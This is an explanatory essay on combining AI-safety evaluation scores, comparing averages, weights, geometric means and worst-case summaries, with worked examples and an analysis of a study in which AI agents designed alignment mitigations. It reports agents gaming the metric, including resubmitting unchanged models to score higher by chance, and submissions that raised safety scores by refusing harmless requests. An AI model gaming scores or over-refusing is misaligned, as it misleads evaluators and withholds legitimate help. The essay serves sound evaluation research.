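In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) used artificial scores for 20 systems on 20 tasks, with a known correct ranking, to test how the scale of scores affects rankings. They report that doubling the scores on one task could produce a ranking error above 90% when systems were ranked by their mean. An error that large is surprising, because doubling the scores on a task that roughly agreed with the other 19 would barely change the order. The more general finding, that a task with large enough scores determines the mean, is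 easier to accept.

One recommended method is to rank the systems on each task and add up the ranks, so that differences in units don't matter. On XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, the system with the third-highest mean score came sixth by this method, although both methods agreed on the top two.

Using ranks would not settle the choice between A and B. B wins on three of the four failure types, but ranking counts its 10-point lead on deception as heavily as A's 50-point lead on sycophancy. Duplicates would still affect the result, since including three sycophancy datasets would turn B's 3–1 lead into a 3–3 tie. The order of two models can also depend on which others are in the comparison. Zhang and Hardt examined eleven benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat the others. In more than half of them, adding weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the length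 of the top group's ranking.

Small leads are the most likely to reverse. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested this on five benchmarks. In each, they kept the half of the questions that least favoured any one model family, such as Llama or Qwen, after allowing for the models' ability. They reweighted these questions to preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty, then looked at pairs of models from different families that had originally scored within one percentage point of each other.

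On four of the benchmarks, 30.9% to 47.1% of these pairs changed order, which was 16.9 to 28.6 percentage points more than when the researchers kept a random half of the questions. On the fifth, WinoGrande, about a third changed order with either half. But only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order, so the overall rankings stayed much the same. A one-point lead in average recovery deserves at least as much caution, because recovery is usually noisier than a single score.

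### Report the weights and the results they would change

The developer should choose the main weights before seeing any results, then also publish the combined result under two or three alternative sets of weights that a reasonable reader might prefer. Several recent papers report checks with alternative weights and find that the choice hardly matters, but their checks were mild.

*Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) combines eight quality scores with weights between 0.10 and 0.20. Switching to equal weights, or to weights that emphasise document retrieval, typically changes the combined scores by less than 3%. *SkillVetBench* (2026), which rates security risks in add-ons for AI agents, scores an average risk profile at 6.65 out of 10 with its own weights and 6.59 with equal weights. The five scores in that profile are all between 1.56 and 2.11 out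 of 3, so almost any weights would give a similar total. This check is therefore weak evidence of how much the weights matter for A, whose recoveries run from 0% to 90%.

The alternative weightings also have to cover the main disagreement about which factors should count more. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a study of self-replication risk in AI agents, combines how often a failure happens with how severe it is. The order of the models barely changes when frequency gets 30%, 40% or 50% of the weight. But none of these weightings puts frequency above severity, so a reader who cares more about frequency can't tell whether the order would hold.

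A check is more informative if readers know how much the weights could have changed the result. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) does this for a system that answers questions about building rules. It gives life-safety questions a weight of 3, compliance questions 2 and general questions 1. These weights changed the error rate by about 4%, but could have changed it by about 17%. The errors were therefore only slightly concentrated in the serious questions, and in most runs the difference was within sampling error.

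Publishing the weights at which the order would reverse is also helpful. For the average of ratios, A's recovery minus B's is +50 points for sycophancy, −10 for deception, −35 for reward hacking and −40 for power seeking. The order reverses where the weighted sum of these differences is zero. If the remaining weight is split equally among the other three types, A leads when sycophancy has more than 36% of the total. For any split of the remaining weight, A leads if sycophancy has more than 44.4% and B leads if it has less than 16.7%.

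The same calculation works for the ratio of averages, using the points removed. A removes 25 more points of sycophancy than B, but 2 fewer of deception, 7 fewer of reward hacking and 2 fewer of power seeking. If the developer raises one weight at a time and leaves the others at 1, B takes the lead once the weight exceeds 8 for power seeking, 8 for deception or 3 for reward hacking. The comparison therefore depends more on the weight of reward hacking than on the weight of power seeking, even though the developer might have expected power seeking to matter most.

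For the invented example, the developer could report:

If each failure type has equal weight, B recovers 47.5% of the gap and A recovers 38.75%. A leads if sycophancy gets more than 36% of the weight and the other types split the rest equally. If the weights match expected use in a chat assistant, A recovers 83.6% and B recovers 42.2%. If all four situations were equally common but power seeking counted 100 times as much as each other type, B would recover 41% and A would recover 9.8%.

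### Are severity weights too subjective?

The weight of 100 for power seeking is not based on any measurement. Two developers could agree on every rate in the table but recommend different mitigations because one chose a weight of 5 and the other chose 100. A developer who has already seen the results could also pick whichever weight favours the mitigation they prefer.

Equal weights are also a judgement. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) says that ranking systems by their mean score follows "unspoken utilitarian principles". Berriaud and Wattenhofer compare tasks to voters and argue that the strong reasons for giving every voter the same influence don't automatically apply to the tasks in a benchmark. In the invented example, the ten-to-one exchange rate between power seeking and sycophancy comes from the sizes of the gaps, not from anyone's view of how harmful each failure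 is.

Severity weights are easier to abuse than equal weights, however, because the developer can set them to any number. Equal weights leave nothing to adjust once the developer has fixed the list of failure types. This is a good reason to use equal weights for the main figure when nobody has an independent basis for judging severity, and to show the severity-weighted figure as an alternative.

With the reversal points, the developer doesn't need to know exactly how severe power seeking is. If the situations are equally common, the developer only needs to decide whether preventing one power-seeking response is worth allowing more than eight sycophantic ones. Someone who puts the right number at 20 and someone who puts it at 200 would both choose B. Some people may think that no number of sycophantic responses is as bad as one power-seeking response. No finite weight represents that view,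 so they should set a separate limit for power seeking.

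## Consider a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results

Some developers may feel that no amount of progress on sycophancy makes up for a complete lack of it on power seeking. A geometric mean builds this view into the headline figure. To calculate it for *n* rows, multiply the recoveries together and take the *n*th root:

$$G = \left(R_1 \times R_2 \times \dots \times R_n\right)^{1/n}$$

For B, the product is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.048, and its fourth root is 46.8%, slightly below B's arithmetic mean of 47.5%. A recovers nothing on power seeking, so its product and score are both zero, even though it recovers 90% of the gap on sycophancy.

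The geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean, and the difference grows as the recoveries spread out. When the recoveries are fairly close together, the difference is roughly their variance divided by twice their mean. For B this gives 0.7 points, which matches the two figures above. The approximation fails for A because one of its rows is zero.

In the last section, changing the weights could move A's average of ratios anywhere between 0% and 90%, but A's geometric mean stays at zero unless power seeking is given no weight.

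Negative recoveries need a special rule. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a mitigation that made two failure types worse could otherwise get a respectable score. Chen and colleagues, whose study of automated researchers is the main published example of this score, set the score to zero if any row's recovery is zero or negative.

This makes the score very sensitive to small changes when a recovery is near zero. If the model with A had sought power in 23 of 400 prompts instead of 24, its recovery in that row would be 5% and its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 24.1%. The difference from the unmitigated model's rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so if the test were repeated, A's recovery in that row could easily be 34% and its score 39%, or its score could still be zero.

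### Averaging and dividing in either order

If every value is positive, the geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, because the root of a quotient equals the quotient of the roots. The developer therefore doesn't have to choose between them. For example, B removes 20, 12, 10 and 2 points from gaps of 50, 20, 20 and 5, so it recovers 40%, 60%, 50% and 40%. The geometric mean of those percentages is 46.8%. Dividing the geometric mean of the points removed, 8.32, by that of the gaps, 17.78, also gives 46.8%.

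The equality holds for gaps and points removed, but not for the misbehaviour rates used to calculate them. Taking geometric means of the unmitigated, mitigated and reference rates and then applying the recovery formula is therefore incorrect. It gives B 46.4%, which differs only slightly from the correct result.

Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean in *How not to lie with statistics* for a related reason. When researchers compare computers by dividing each result by a baseline machine's result, the geometric mean ranks the computers in the same order whichever machine is the baseline. Changing the reference for recovery is like changing the baseline machine. Moving the sycophancy reference from 10% to 40% reversed the order of A and B on the average of ratios. If A had sought power 23 times, the same change would raise A's geometric mean from 24.1% to 30.3% and B's from 46.8%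 to 58.9%. A's score would stay at 51% of B's because the new reference multiplies both scores by the same factor.

However, the order under a geometric mean can depend on whether the developer averages the share of the gap removed or the share remaining. The arithmetic mean gives consistent results either way. A leaves 10%, 50%, 85% and 100% of the four gaps, and the geometric mean of these is 45.4%, which would mean a recovery of 54.6%. The same calculation gives a recovery of 48.2% for B, so A now ranks first, although it scored zero when the shares removed were averaged.

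For safety work, the developer should take the geometric mean of the share of each gap removed, and report that choice explicitly. The share remaining is a poor choice because if a mitigation completely closed one gap, that gap's zero would make the whole mean zero. The mitigation would then appear to have recovered 100% overall, even if it did nothing for the other failure types.

Another objection, this one of principle, is that a geometric mean of recoveries isn't proportional to the number of bad responses prevented, just as a geometric mean of speedups isn't proportional to the total time a user waits. In equal-sized tests, A prevents more bad responses than B but scores zero.

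### Ten failure types, scored separately

Chen and colleagues had AI agents optimise the geometric mean. For each failure type, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and tried each one on a small open-weight model, training it for about 30 minutes on a single GPU. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and returned the scores. The agents knew which benchmarks were used but never saw the test items.

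Each method's overall score was the geometric mean of its recoveries, with a perfect score as the reference on every benchmark. The researchers chose the geometric mean over the arithmetic mean because they wanted methods that improved every benchmark. The table lists the best score for each failure type.

| Failure type | Model trained | Best geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
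| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The ten scores average 58.7%, but no single model achieved that average, because each score comes from a different method and the methods were applied to five different models. Nobody tested whether the reward-hacking method made sycophancy worse. The scores also aren't comparable with the 0.97 that Anthropic reported for its earlier weak-to-strong experiments, because the reference in those experiments was not a perfect score.

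The study had rules to keep very small gaps out of the scores. The researchers paired a model with a failure type only if the untrained model scored above 0.05 and below 0.9 on every benchmark and each benchmark had at least 25 independently graded items. A score near zero may mean that the model cannot do the task at all, and a score above 0.9 leaves little to recover.

These rules are weaker than a minimum of three standard errors. If a model gets just under 90% of 25 items right, the gap is 10 points and the standard error is 6. But the benchmarks averaged about 200 items, which lowers the standard error to about 2 points. The typical row would therefore meet the three-standard-error minimum even with the smallest permitted gap. Among the models that qualified, the researchers chose the one with the most room to improve, so the results describe models that were unusually prone to each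 failure.

Each score is also the best of many attempts, usually 150 or more (44 for reward hacking), so luck probably raised it a little. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods for cheating, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its failure type, and none became a reported result. The deception result, at least, doesn't seem to have been a fluke, because Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs.

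For a stronger check, the researchers used one benchmark per failure type that the agents had never seen or been told about. The method with the highest score beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failure types. The researchers also applied their selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and those models improved too.

The score doesn't include any loss of general ability, so the researchers checked that separately, rejecting a method if the trained model's 95% interval on a test of general knowledge, school maths or instruction-following fell entirely below the untrained model's. This catches only large losses, since a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 points on instruction-following before failing. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized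 Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a version of the study with a milder title, says in its abstract that general ability was "largely" preserved.

### A zero and a 26% in detail

Chen and colleagues let one team train against a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method recovered 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. The arithmetic mean of the three is 20.3%, which looks like a weak but real improvement, while the geometric score is zero.

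Zero is arguably the better summary of a method that worked on one benchmark out of three, but it doesn't distinguish this method from one that did nothing. Even if the −11.9% had been +1%, the geometric mean would have been only about 5%. The method also closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark, which tests a model that uses tools. This result contradicts the researchers' conclusion that the method was specific to the benchmark it was trained for. The improvement carried over to one unfamiliar test but not to two others, both based on an online game about stealing passwords and hijacking a model.

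A larger experiment on jailbreaks gives better support for using several benchmarks. Three teams of eight agents optimised one benchmark each, and the typical agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the gap on its team's benchmark. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team hadn't optimised. For every team, one score improved and two got worse, and the average was within 0.03 of the untrained model's.

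Sycophancy shows how much an ordinary-looking score can conceal. The best method scored 26.4% over three benchmarks. It closed 67.7% of the gap on one that tests whether a model's feedback on a piece of writing changes with the user's opinion of it, and 33.3% on one built from posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. The third benchmark tests whether a model changes its factual answers to please the user. The study doesn't give a separate result for it, but the other numbers determine it:

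$$\frac{0.264^3}{0.677 \times 0.333} \approx 0.08$$

The method therefore closed only about 8% of the gap on factual answers, the benchmark closest to the study's own definition of sycophancy. A reader who sees only the geometric mean of 26% could assume that all three results were near 26%. The arithmetic mean, about 36%, doesn't reveal the weak result either.

The score gave the agents a strong reason to work on the benchmark with the 8% result. Raising that result by 8 points would have lifted the overall score from 26% to about 33%, while the same gain on the feedback benchmark would have lifted it to only 27%.

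The researchers also ran versions of the sycophancy search with fewer training techniques allowed. Plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, scored 4.5% when the agents could create their own examples and 6.0% when they could use only public data. Both versions closed about 40% of the gap on feedback but only 1.1% and 1.5%, respectively, on the advice posts. Their ranking depends on differences of a point or two in the low-scoring rows. The researchers say it may reflect variation between runs, which is a reasonable reading.

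Adding one technique, a penalty for drifting from the predictions of a frozen copy of the model, raised the score to 18.7%. Removing the remaining restrictions raised it to 26.4%. The implied recovery on factual answers is about 8% in both runs, so the last improvement came almost entirely from the advice posts, where recovery rose from 12.9% to 33.3%.

The zero rule also affects the comparison in which the agents beat human experts. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven failure types, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven. On three failure types, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, whereas the agents saw the result of each attempt and could work on whichever benchmark was lowering the score. One person who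 proposed a method for deception avoided training on pairs of better and worse answers, partly because a worse result on one benchmark would have reduced the total to zero. Chen and colleagues don't treat the human and agent scores as directly comparable.

### Check the score against open-ended conversations

Benchmarks use fixed questions, so the researchers also tested the models with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One language model, the auditor, receives a description of the failure, invents new scenarios to provoke it, and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The researchers didn't use Petri to choose methods in the main experiments, so it was an independent test of the benchmark scores.

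The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure type and conversation length, but the size of the improvement varied much more than the benchmark scores would suggest. For example, the deception and prompt-injection methods had similar geometric means, 82% and 79%. In three-turn audits, however, the prompt-injection method reduced the average rating from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the possible reduction, since a perfect rating is 1. The deception method reduced the average rating from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the possible reduction.

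The researchers also audited weaker methods for these two failure types. A deception method near the middle of the ranking received an average rating of 5.4, slightly better than the winner's 5.7, although the difference is within sampling error. A method near the bottom had a geometric mean just above zero and a rating of 8.1, worse than the untrained model's. A small positive geometric mean is therefore weak evidence that a model has become safer, even though it means every benchmark improved.

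In another experiment, the researchers accepted a proposal only if a language model judged it sufficiently original. For sycophancy, this raised the best geometric mean from 23% to 34%, but the resulting model did worse in the audits, barely better than the untrained one. For power seeking, the best score was 41% with or without the originality rule, but the more original method was far safer in the audits. These are single runs, but in both cases the geometric mean did not reflect how the methods compared in the audits.

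### Score ten failure types together

The main experiments could not detect a method that fixed one failure type and worsened another. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two larger experiments, one on GLM-4-32B and one on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, in which twelve agents spent a week improving the model on ten failure types together. They used Petri instead of the benchmarks, with 548 conversations for each submission, and changed the list of failure types to include, for example, self-harm and emotional reliance.

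The researchers replaced the plain geometric mean with a coverage-weighted one. If a method improves *k* of the ten failure types, and $c_i$ is the recovery on each of those, the score is

$$\frac{k}{10} \times \left(\prod_{\text{improved } i} c_i\right)^{1/k}$$

The score is the fraction of failure types that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of their recovered-gap percentages. A method that completely fixes one failure type and leaves nine unchanged scores 10%, whereas a plain geometric mean would be zero.

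The researchers justify the change by saying that most failure types were already close to the safest rating in the untrained model, so one of them could easily fail to improve and reduce the whole score to zero. The published ratings don't support this. GLM-4-32B had an average rating of 6.20 before training, on a scale where 1 is safest. If six of its ten ratings had been 3 or lower, the average could not have exceeded 5.8, even with the other four at the maximum of 10. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct started even higher, at 6.54. The claim may be true of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers trained with the same set-up, but they don't publish its starting ratings.

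The results provide a better argument for the change. Only 116 of the 340 submissions for GLM-4-32B improved all ten failure types. A plain geometric mean would have given the other 224 a score of zero, so the agents couldn't have told a near miss from a useless method. For the larger model, 86 of 227 submissions would have scored zero. Adding rows makes it more likely that at least one will fall below zero, whatever the size of the gaps.

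The new formula is also flawed, because a small improvement can lower the score. A's geometric mean over the three failure types that improved is 40.7%, and multiplying by three-quarters gives a score of 30.5%. If A also recovered 5% of the power-seeking gap, all four types would count and the score would fall to 24.1%. A would have to recover about 13% of that gap to return to 30.5%.

With ten failure types, improving the last one raises the score only if its recovery is more than about 35% of the geometric mean of the other nine. The formula also treats a failure type that got much worse the same as one that didn't change. The researchers rejected any submission that made any failure type worse by a statistically significant amount, which limits the second problem but not the first.

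### The GLM-4-32B result

The best accepted submission for GLM-4-32B scored 21.6%. The table compares it with the highest-scoring submission overall (48.0%), which the researchers rejected.

| Failure type | Best accepted | Highest-scoring, rejected | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful tasks | 9.4% | 43.2% | +33.8 |
| Misinformation | 11.8% | 17.8% | +6.0 |
| Self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% | +44.5 |
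| Emotional reliance | 14.2% | 30.2% | +16.0 |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% | +47.8 |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% | +25.7 |
| Harassment or hate | 32.5% | 88.3% | +55.8 |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% | −6.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 42.5% | 73.7% | +31.2 |
| Sexual content | 53.7% | 76.7% | +23.0 |
| **Coverage-weighted geometric mean** | **21.6%** | **48.0%** | **+26.4** |
| Arithmetic mean | 25.5% | 53.2% | +27.7 |
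| Median | 19.8% | 53.2% | +33.4 |

Both submissions improved all ten failure types, so their coverage is complete and the score is an ordinary geometric mean. For the accepted submission, we can also calculate the ratio of averages. Its average rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92, which is 1.28 of a possible 5.20 points, or 24.6%.

The four summaries of the accepted submission lie between 19.8% and 25.5%, although its recoveries range from 9.4% to 53.7%. The choice of average mattered far less here than for A, whose figures ranged from zero to 61.1%. The submission's gaps were large, none of its recoveries was close to zero, and recovery had little relationship with gap size.

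None of the four scores shows that help with harmful tasks, possibly the most dangerous item on the list, improved least. The coverage-weighted score is especially uninformative about this. If the submission had made no progress on harmful tasks, its coverage-weighted score would have been nine-tenths of the geometric mean of the other nine items, or 21.4%, while a plain geometric mean would have fallen to zero. The actual 9.4% recovery therefore added only about 0.3 points to the coverage-weighted score.

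### Refuse more and score higher

The rejected submission recovered more of the gap than the accepted one on nine of the ten failure types. The researchers rejected it because it had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. Refusing more often can improve many ratings at once, because it prevents hateful writing and encouragement of self-harm as well as harmful help.

A geometric mean does not stop refusal from inflating the combined score. It penalises methods that work on only some of the rows, but refusal tends to improve nearly all of them. The jailbreak experiment had the same problem on StrongREJECT as on HarmBench. Methods that failed the refusal check closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for methods that passed.

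For the joint runs, the judge also rated each audit conversation for over-refusal, from 1 for no refusal or a justified one to 10 for refusing a completely harmless request. The untrained GLM-4-32B averaged 1.011, and the upper end of its 95% interval was 1.024. The researchers rejected any submission whose own interval was entirely above 1.024. The submission that scored 48.0% averaged 1.871, with an interval from 1.719 to 2.028.

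An average of 1.871 means the model was far from refusing everything. If every unjustified refusal had received a 10, just under 10% of the conversations would have contained one. If each had received a 5, the figure would have been about 22%. Some developers might accept that in return for more than twice the recovery. The researchers' rule doesn't allow any such trade-off, and they fixed it in advance because agents searching for a high score would otherwise keep accepting more unjustified refusals to get more recovery. Every submission that scored between 21.6% and 48.0% failed the same check, as did 69 of the 73 submissions that the researchers rejected.

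The accepted submission only just passed, averaging 1.047 with the lower end of its interval at 1.024, the same as the limit. One would expect a narrow pass after hundreds of attempts to score as highly as possible without crossing a limit. The best estimate is that the accepted model also refuses slightly too often. The ratings come from the audit's adversarial conversations, so they don't directly show how often the model would refuse an ordinary user's harmless question.

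The larger model showed the same pattern, with higher scores. Its best accepted submission reached 38.7% and passed the refusal check by 0.001. All twelve rejected submissions that scored higher failed that check, and the top four had also become worse at school maths.

The researchers ran two other checks for ways a model can look safe without being safe. One rejected models that produced incoherent text, which a judge would not flag as harmful. The other rejected models that had become more likely to recognise the audit as a test. A developer who publishes any recovery score needs similar checks, and should report how much recovery methods that failed them could achieve.

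### The Claude Opus 4.8 result: 65 against 72

In the study's most realistic experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This model was somewhat more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score across ten failure types. The released Claude Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

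Dividing the two figures gives 90%. If they came from a single row, we could say that the automated method recovered 90% of what Anthropic's own training achieved. Both figures would be shares of the same distance from the early version to perfection, so dividing them would change the reference from perfection to the released model.

For ten rows it is correct only in a narrow sense. If both figures are geometric means with full coverage, dividing them gives the geometric mean of the ten recoveries measured against the released model. But a geometric mean of 90% could mean recoveries of 180% on half the failure types and 45% on the other half. Chen and colleagues don't give the individual values for either model. If either model failed to improve some failure types, the coverage factor would also affect the quotient, which would no longer be an average of recoveries.

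The 65% is also the best of more than 50 attempts to score well on this audit, so it is more likely than the 72% to be an overestimate. Even without that problem, a 7-point gap with no published interval is hard to interpret. "About 90% on this audit" is a fair rough description, as long as nobody reads it as 90% of the benefit of Anthropic's training.

Anthropic describes the method as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, because it used only about 2,400 training examples. That comparison is also weak because the production procedure has to deal with many problems outside the ten that the audit measured, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvements would persist after further training on other tasks.

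### When to use a geometric mean

The geometric mean works well for combining several benchmarks of the same failure type, which is how the main experiments used it. If a method improves one prompt-injection benchmark and does nothing for two others, the improvement is probably specific to that benchmark, and a score near zero is a reasonable warning. The geometric mean is also a good target for an automated search, because a gain on the weakest benchmark raises the score more than a gain of the same size on any other.

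The geometric mean is less suitable as the headline figure for A and B. It gives A a score of 0%, the same as a mitigation that had no effect or one that doubled every failure rate. Like the average of ratios, it weights the 5-point power-seeking gap the same as the 50-point sycophancy gap, and it adds the risk that a single response out of 400 will move the result by 24 points. Coverage weighting reduces the effect of the zero, but a developer who uses it should check whether leaving out the weakest failure type would raise the score.

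If the developer publishes a geometric mean, it should appear with the arithmetic mean and the recovery in every row. B's geometric mean is 46.8% and its arithmetic mean is 47.5%, so readers can see that its results are fairly even. For A, the two means are 0% and 38.75%, and readers need the rows to see that power seeking brings the geometric mean to zero.

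## Report the worst failure type

Readers who see only A's average, whether 38.75% or 61.1%, can't tell that power seeking didn't improve at all. The developer can show this by publishing the result for the worst failure type beside the average. This adds one number and requires no weights, but the developer has to decide what "worst" means and allow for noise, which distorts a minimum much more than an average.

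### Why the worst result matters for safety

An average lets progress on one failure type make up for a lack of progress on another. With A, the model agrees with false beliefs much less often but seeks power as often as before, and someone harmed by the power seeking gains nothing from the reduced sycophancy. This argument holds only if reducing one harm can't make up for the other, either because different people suffer them or because one is too serious to trade. A developer who is willing to trade one harm against the other should use a weighted sum, because the worst result ignores every other failure type.

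Attackers look for a model's weak point and can try again when they fail, which also violates the assumption behind averaging that situations arise regardless of the model's weaknesses. Suppose someone makes 50 independent attempts to get a covert, power-seeking action out of the model. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or 95%, for the unmitigated model and for A. It is 87% for B and 39% for the reference. B recovers 40% of the gap in the success rate per attempt, but only 15% of the gap in the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

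This argument applies only if someone wants the failure and can find and provoke it. That is a reasonable assumption for jailbreaks and prompt injection, but few people try to make a model invent facts. Attackers also have particular goals, so the failure type they want may not be the one with the lowest recovery.

A rare failure can also cause most of the harm. If we again treat one power-seeking response as being as harmful as 100 others, power seeking accounts for 85% of the excess harm before mitigation, although it occurs in only 6% of tests. But this is a reason to report the most severe failure type, which may not be the one that improved least. If A had recovered 0% for sycophancy and 90% for power seeking, its lowest recovery would be 0%, yet it would have removed over three-quarters of the excess harm.

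The average is a better guide than the lowest result when the harms are similar, the developer knows how often each situation arises, and nobody is choosing situations to exploit the model. Suppose one mitigation recovers 45% of each of four gaps, and another recovers 90% of three gaps and 40% of the fourth. The first has the higher minimum, but few developers would choose it unless the fourth failure was far more serious than the rest.

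### Three meanings of "worst"

The worst failure type could mean the one with the lowest recovery, the one with the largest remaining excess, or the one that still does the most harm. The table gives figures for the first two.

| Failure type | Recovery with A | Remaining excess with A | Recovery with B | Remaining excess with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 90% | 5 points | 40% | 30 points |
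| Deception | 50% | 10 points | 60% | 8 points |
| Reward hacking | 15% | 17 points | 50% | 10 points |
| Power seeking | 0% | 5 points | 40% | 3 points |

With A, power seeking has the lowest recovery, but reward hacking has the largest remaining excess. The choice of measure also affects which mitigation looks better. B's lowest recovery is 40%, compared with 0% for A, but its largest remaining excess is 30 points, compared with 17 for A.

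Recovery doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so a recovery of 0% could leave an excess of 5 points or 50. Remaining excess depends on how the developer built the test. If the developer doubled the sycophancy test by adding prompts on which no model could misbehave, B's excess there would fall from 30 points to 15. B's largest excess would then be smaller than A's, although neither model had changed.

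Which remaining failure is most harmful depends on severity. If all four situations are equally common and one power-seeking response is as harmful as *w* responses of any other type, the remaining harm from power seeking is 5*w* with A and 3*w* with B. Power seeking becomes A's most harmful failure when *w* exceeds 3.4, because 5*w* is then more than the 17 points of reward hacking, and it becomes B's when *w* exceeds 10. A's worst remaining harm is smaller than B's when *w* is below 6 and larger when *w* is above 6.

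The developer should therefore name the failure type and give its rates alongside the percentage. A sentence such as "The lowest recovery with A was 0%, for power seeking, which stayed at 6% against a reference of 1%" gives readers enough to judge how much the result matters.

### Choose a summary of the worst results

The minimum is the simplest summary, but there are others that use more of the table.

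| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest recovery | 0% | 40% |
| Mean of the two lowest recoveries | 7.5% | 40% |
| Failure types below 50% | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Failure types below 30% | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Every failure type reaches a 30% floor | No | Yes |

Adding more sycophancy datasets with the same results reversed the order of the averages, but it doesn't change the minimum. The minimum can also be negative, so it distinguishes a mitigation that did nothing from one that caused harm, unlike scores that fall to zero when one row fails. However, A could close the whole deception gap without raising its minimum.

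**The mean of the worst two** rises with progress on reward hacking as well as power seeking. It is more sensitive to duplicates, because a second power-seeking dataset with the same result would lower A's figure from 7.5% to 0%.

**Counting the failure types below a threshold** is easy to understand, but the result can depend heavily on the threshold. A and B tie at a threshold of 50%, while B is clearly better at 30%. A's recovery for deception is exactly 50%, so one more deceptive response out of 400 would raise A's count from two to three.

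**A required floor** sets the minimum recovery a mitigation must reach on each failure type to pass. The floor can vary by failure type. If it were 80% for power seeking and 30% for everything else, both mitigations would fail. For a rare, severe failure, a maximum rate is often clearer, such as power seeking in no more than 2% of tests. The developer still needs to publish the recoveries, because a pass or fail doesn't show how far a mitigation exceeded or missed the floor.

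Chen and colleagues' best accepted submission scored 21.6% on GLM-4-32B, and these summaries add useful information to that score. Its lowest recovery was 9.4%, for help with harmful tasks, and the mean of its two lowest was 10.6%. Recovery was below 25% on six of the ten failure types. The submission that the researchers rejected for refusing too often had a higher minimum, 17.8%, so the minimum doesn't guard against over-refusal either.

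### Worst-group accuracy

Machine-learning researchers were already using the minimum to evaluate models that do well on average but badly for some groups of data. They call it worst-group accuracy. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) defines it as

$$\text{WGA}(\theta, D) = \min_{g} \text{acc}(\theta, D_g)$$

where θ is the model, $D_g$ is the data from group *g* and acc is the model's accuracy on that data.

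Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to minimise its loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, on the worst group instead of on average. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this didn't work by itself for large neural networks. Such networks can fit all their training data perfectly, so the loss is close to zero for every group and there is no worst group left to improve. Some groups still did badly on new data. When the researchers also stopped training early or penalised large weights more than usual, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

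The same problem could affect mitigations. If a developer trains a mitigation on the same prompts used to measure the worst failure type, the minimum may look excellent on those prompts but be poor on others, so it has to be measured on prompts not used in training.

A later paper, *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping*, adapts the method to private training, which limits what a model can reveal about individual training examples. It also explains that minimising the worst group's loss is equivalent to minimising the loss on the least favourable of all possible mixtures of the groups, because that mixture puts all the weight on one group. For the same reason, A's minimum of 0% was the lowest average of ratios that any weighting could give it. If no failure type may have more than half the weight, the lowest possible average is 7.5%, the mean of the worst two.

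In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, a theoretical study of a one-neuron model, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a gentler restriction, an optional penalty for moving away from equal weights. With no penalty, only the worst group counts, and as the penalty grows, the result approaches the ordinary average. A developer who finds the minimum too extreme and the average too forgiving could choose something in between, but would have to justify the size of the penalty.

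### Noise lowers the minimum

Suppose a mitigation truly recovers 60% of the gap for each of ten failure types, and each estimate has a standard error of 10 points. The average of the ten estimates will usually be close to 60%, but the lowest will average about 45% because it is the one with the largest downward error. Adding more failure types lowers the expected minimum further, even if the mitigation works equally well on all of them.

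The other summaries have the same problem. The mean of the worst two estimates would be about 47% on average. One or two of the ten estimates would typically fall below 50%, although none of the true recoveries does. If the developer required every estimate to reach 50%, this mitigation would fail about 82% of the time.

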